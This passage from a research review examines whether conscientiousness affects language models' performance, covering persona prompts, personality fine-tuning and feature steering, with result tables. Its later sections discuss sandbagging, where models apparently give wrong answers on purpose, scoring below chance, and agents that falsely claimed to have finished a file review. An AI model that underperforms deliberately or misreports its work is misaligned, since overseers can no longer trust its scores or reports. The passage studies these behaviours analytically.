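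The safety tests included TruthfulQA, which offers common misconceptions as wrong answers, and ETHICS, which has five sets of questions about moral judgement. In a test of sycophancy, the researchers disputed a model's answers to factual questions and recorded how often it changed them. The table shows percentages without a personality prompt and with the low-conscientiousness prompt. The ETHICS figures are averages of the five sets.

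| Model | TruthfulQA, none | TruthfulQA, low | ETHICS, none | ETHICS, low | Changed answer, none | Changed answer, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 44.4 | 81.0 | 50.6 | 9.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.5 | 43.3 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 79.2 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 | 61.9 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2 | 65.0 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 40.5 | 80.7 |

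Fitz and colleagues describe losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tasks. That range fits GPT-4.1's results and some of Llama 3 70B's, but the other three models lost much less, and the smallest one did slightly better on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1 also changed its answers much more often, but this is hard to attribute to carelessness because the prompt described someone "extremely unsure", and we would expect an unsure person to back down.

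The researchers also count a lower score on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, as a decline on a safety measure. GPT-4.1's scores on the test's three parts fell by 14 to 19 points, about as much as its MMLU score. But a model that gives fewer correct answers about weapons is not obviously less safe, so this result is better evidence of a loss of knowledge than of a loss of safety.

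Raising conscientiousness had mixed effects on safety. On questions about duties, the high-conscientiousness prompt raised GPT-4.1's score by 3.5 points and Llama 3 70B's by 6.9, but lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 5.8. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, all five models scored 3 to 5 points higher with the medium prompt than with the high one.

The low prompt's effect held on average when the researchers varied the prompt's tone, adjective order and closing instruction, as well as the temperature. Across these variations, MMLU scores averaged 86.2% with high-conscientiousness prompts and 82.2% with low ones. The gap was wider on TruthfulQA, where the scores were 79.9% and 66.5%.

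Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models may react more strongly because they are better at acting out a description. The larger of the two Llama 3 models lost more on both MMLU and TruthfulQA, which fits this idea. But DeepSeek-V3 had the highest normal MMLU score and lost the least.

### Training on careful and careless replies

A prompt affects only the conversation it appears in, whereas further training changes the model's parameters. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted models to learn how people with different personalities write, instead of relying on lists of adjectives. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores and trained a version of Llama 3 8B for each trait to write like authors who scored high or low on it.

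They then used these five models to influence how another model replied in everyday conversations. The researchers combined the two models' logits, the numbers from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text:

$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

Here *z*<sub>base</sub> comes from the ordinary model, *z*<sub>expert</sub> comes from the model trained on posts, and γ sets how strongly the second influences the output. The method produced a high and a low reply for every trait in each of 10,000 conversations, for a total of 100,000 replies. A separate classifier, trained on the Facebook posts, correctly identified the intended level of conscientiousness in 80% of a sample of posts written by the trained models.

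Finally, the researchers trained Llama 3 models on these replies in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the reply with the desired level of the trait over the opposite reply to the same message. Both methods moved the 70B model's BFI conscientiousness score from 4.4 to 5.0 in the high version and to about 1.5 in the low one.

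The table gives the 70B model's results on several kinds of reasoning test, first with high conscientiousness and then with low. The last column shows the effect of a prompt without training.

| Type of test | Unaltered | Fine-tuning, high / low | DPO, high / low | Prompt only, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 46.6 | 50.9 / 46.8 | 44.7 / 37.6 | 42.9 / 39.9 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 64.7 / 62.5 | 61.6 / 54.4 | 53.2 / 32.1 |
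| TruthfulQA | 58.6 | 55.6 / 50.8 | 64.6 / 38.5 | 55.9 / 45.2 |
| Common sense | 53.7 | 79.4 / 73.2 | 51.6 / 48.4 | 51.5 / 49.8 |
| General reasoning | 54.0 | 53.7 / 51.4 | 43.0 / 32.2 | 36.2 / 42.6 |
| Average | 54.5 | 60.9 / 56.9 | 53.1 / 42.2 | 47.9 / 41.9 |

The high-conscientiousness version did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was general reasoning with a prompt alone, where it scored 6.4 points lower. This category includes MMLU, so the result also differs from the pattern Fitz and colleagues found.

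Models made more conscientious did not reliably outscore the unaltered model. With DPO or a prompt alone, the high-conscientiousness version had a lower average than the unaltered model. Fine-tuning raised the high-conscientiousness model's average to 60.9, but it also raised the low-conscientiousness model's average, and models trained on low neuroticism or low extraversion averaged slightly above 60.9. Most of the gain came from the common-sense tests, where every fine-tuned model scored above 73. The training data probably helped with those tests regardless of the personality it portrayed.

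Comparing the high and low versions is more informative because both had the same kind of training. The average gap between them was 4 points with fine-tuning and about 11 with DPO. These gaps may not come from conscientiousness alone. Less conscientious people may write posts with simpler arguments or more mistakes, and a model that learned to imitate those posts might do worse on tests for that reason.

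Li and colleagues say the results match research linking conscientiousness to better reasoning in people. The human evidence supports a link with school and university performance, but not with intelligence.

### Changing an internal feature

A prompt or a set of training examples can change many things about a model at once. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tried to isolate conscientiousness inside one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Another 2026 paper by the same researchers, *From Representations to Behaviors*, describes the same feature and explains more fully how they selected it, so the two papers count as one line of evidence.

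The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. To find a feature for conscientiousness, they generated 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, such as a boss relying on someone to finish a project that day, but one gave a careful reaction and the other a careless one.

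They counted how many careful and how many careless sentences activated each feature. They kept a feature if the two counts differed by at least 80 and it was active in at least 20% of the careful or careless sentences. The researchers then strengthened and weakened the remaining features while the model answered open questions, and kept only those that changed its answers in the expected direction. A language model judged the answers first, and psychologists checked its decisions.

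The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active in 347 careful sentences and 31 careless ones. After another model reworded all the sentences, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature does not simply respond to particular words. Another feature was active in 88.4% of the careful sentences and 9.6% of the careless ones, but changing it hardly affected the model's answers. A feature can therefore respond to descriptions of conscientiousness without much influence on what the model writes.

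To raise or lower a feature, the researchers changed the model's internal state **h** at one layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\phi\,\mathbf{w}$$

The vector **w** is the feature's direction in the internal state, φ is the feature's highest activation during the autoencoder's training, and α sets the strength. α was 5 or −5 in the main tests.

On TRAIT, the personality test that uses scenarios, the unaltered model chose the conscientious option in 87.0% of its valid answers. Raising the feature increased this share to 90.4%, and lowering the feature reduced it to 82.9%. At least 96% of the model's answers were valid after either change, so it could still respond coherently.

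The researchers also used SocialEval, a test of social and self-management skills. These are some of the results they highlight for conscientiousness:

| Skill | Feature lowered | Unaltered | Feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork | 43.5% | 61.1% | 63.2% |
| Stress regulation | 47.2% | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| Responsibility management | 44.6% | 57.1% | 61.8% |
| Ethical competence | 43.9% | 46.5% | 61.5% |
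| Information processing | 47.1% | 47.2% | 50.8% |

Lowering the feature usually had a larger effect than raising it, with ethical competence as the main exception. The increases could easily be due to chance. For responsibility management, raising the feature gained only about two correct answers, since the published percentages match 25 correct out of 55 or 56 with the feature lowered, 32 with it unchanged and 34 with it raised.

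It is also doubtful that the feature represents conscientiousness specifically. Lowering it reduced scores for trust and optimism about as much as for responsibility. The feature was active mostly at full stops in the sentences used to find it. Zhang and colleagues infer that it summarises the preceding sentence, but it might be summarising whether the sentence describes desirable behaviour in general.

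These tasks are also weak tests of ability. In a question about managing responsibilities, the responsible option is likely to be the correct one, so a model that becomes more inclined to choose responsible options will score higher without becoming more capable. Scores on a mathematics or programming test would depend less directly on the trait.

### Losing an ability and not using it

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model may do badly on purpose. If a prompt describes a careless person, the model might give the wrong answers that person would give, even though it could have answered correctly. The lower score would then measure how well the model acts rather than a drop in its ability. Fitz and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call it a form of sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability.

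A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't erase the knowledge stored in them. At most, it can keep the model from using that knowledge in one conversation. A lower test score doesn't show whether the model failed to recall answers or deliberately got them wrong. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU fell from 84.6% to 67.8%. That drop would occur if the model could no longer recall about 26% of the answers it normally gets right and guessed among four options instead, or if it knew them all and deliberately got 20% of them wrong.

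Some of GPT-4.1's other results suggest that it was acting. The ETHICS questions on everyday morality have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, but the model scored 38.7% with the careless prompt. To do worse than chance, it would have to identify some of the right answers and then choose the wrong ones, unless many of its replies were unusable and the scorer counted them as wrong.

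The researchers also combined the careless description with one of a disagreeable, outgoing person. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 rated its conscientiousness at 1.17, almost the same as the 1.10 with the careless description alone. But its MMLU score was 83.7%, less than a point below normal, so very low self-rated conscientiousness was not enough to lower the score much. The model may have taken the careless description to mean someone who gets things wrong, and the combined one to mean someone unpleasant but competent.

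A careless person makes errors by rushing or failing to check, whereas a model acting careless may pick wrong answers to fit the character. When a model only has to choose a letter, it has little work to skip, so its mistakes are more likely to be part of the act. Mathematics problems with several steps leave more room for real carelessness, and the careless prompt in *BIG5-CHAT* lowered the mathematics score from 59.8% without a prompt to 32.1%. But a model can also write out a wrong calculation because it suits the character.

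Training could have damaged the models' abilities, because it changes their parameters. However, Li and colleagues named the trait and its level in the prompt when they tested the trained models, so those models may have been acting too. Testing them again without that instruction would help show which happened. If the low-conscientiousness version then scored normally, it had kept the ability and was not using it. Researchers could also ask a model with a careless persona what a careful expert would answer, since it could reply correctly only if it still had the knowledge.

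### Why an effect of care need not appear across models

Even if care does improve a model's work, more capable models need not be more careful. Job performance in people shows how both can be true. Conscientiousness is one of the most reliable predictors of how well people do their jobs, according to a body of research that Zhang and colleagues cite, yet it is almost unrelated to intelligence. Suppose job performance *P* depends on ability *A*, care *C* and other influences *E*:

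$$P = 0.5A + 0.25C + E$$

If the three influences are independent, and *A*, *C* and *P* each have a standard deviation of 1, care correlates .25 with performance and 0 with ability. Anyone who became more careful would do better work, whatever their ability. Among language models, the correlation between care and ability depends on how developers train them. If some developers produce able but careless models and others produce careful but less able ones, the correlation could be zero or negative, even though more care would help every one of them.

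Researchers measure a model's capability by its test scores, so if care improved those scores, careful models would look more capable, and self-rated conscientiousness should correlate somewhat with capability. The MMLU results suggest why it might not. Scores hardly changed between the medium and high prompts, and all five models' normal self-ratings lay between those two levels. Only an extreme description of carelessness clearly affected scores, and companies do not release assistants that describe themselves that way. Among the five models, normal self-ratings had a correlation of −.39 with MMLU scores, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.95 to .75.

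Care could have a larger effect on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed more defects than agents that covered every file, but the runs may have differed in other ways. Raising and lowering one model's conscientiousness during such a review would show whether the model opens more files when its conscientiousness is raised, and whether it then finds more defects.
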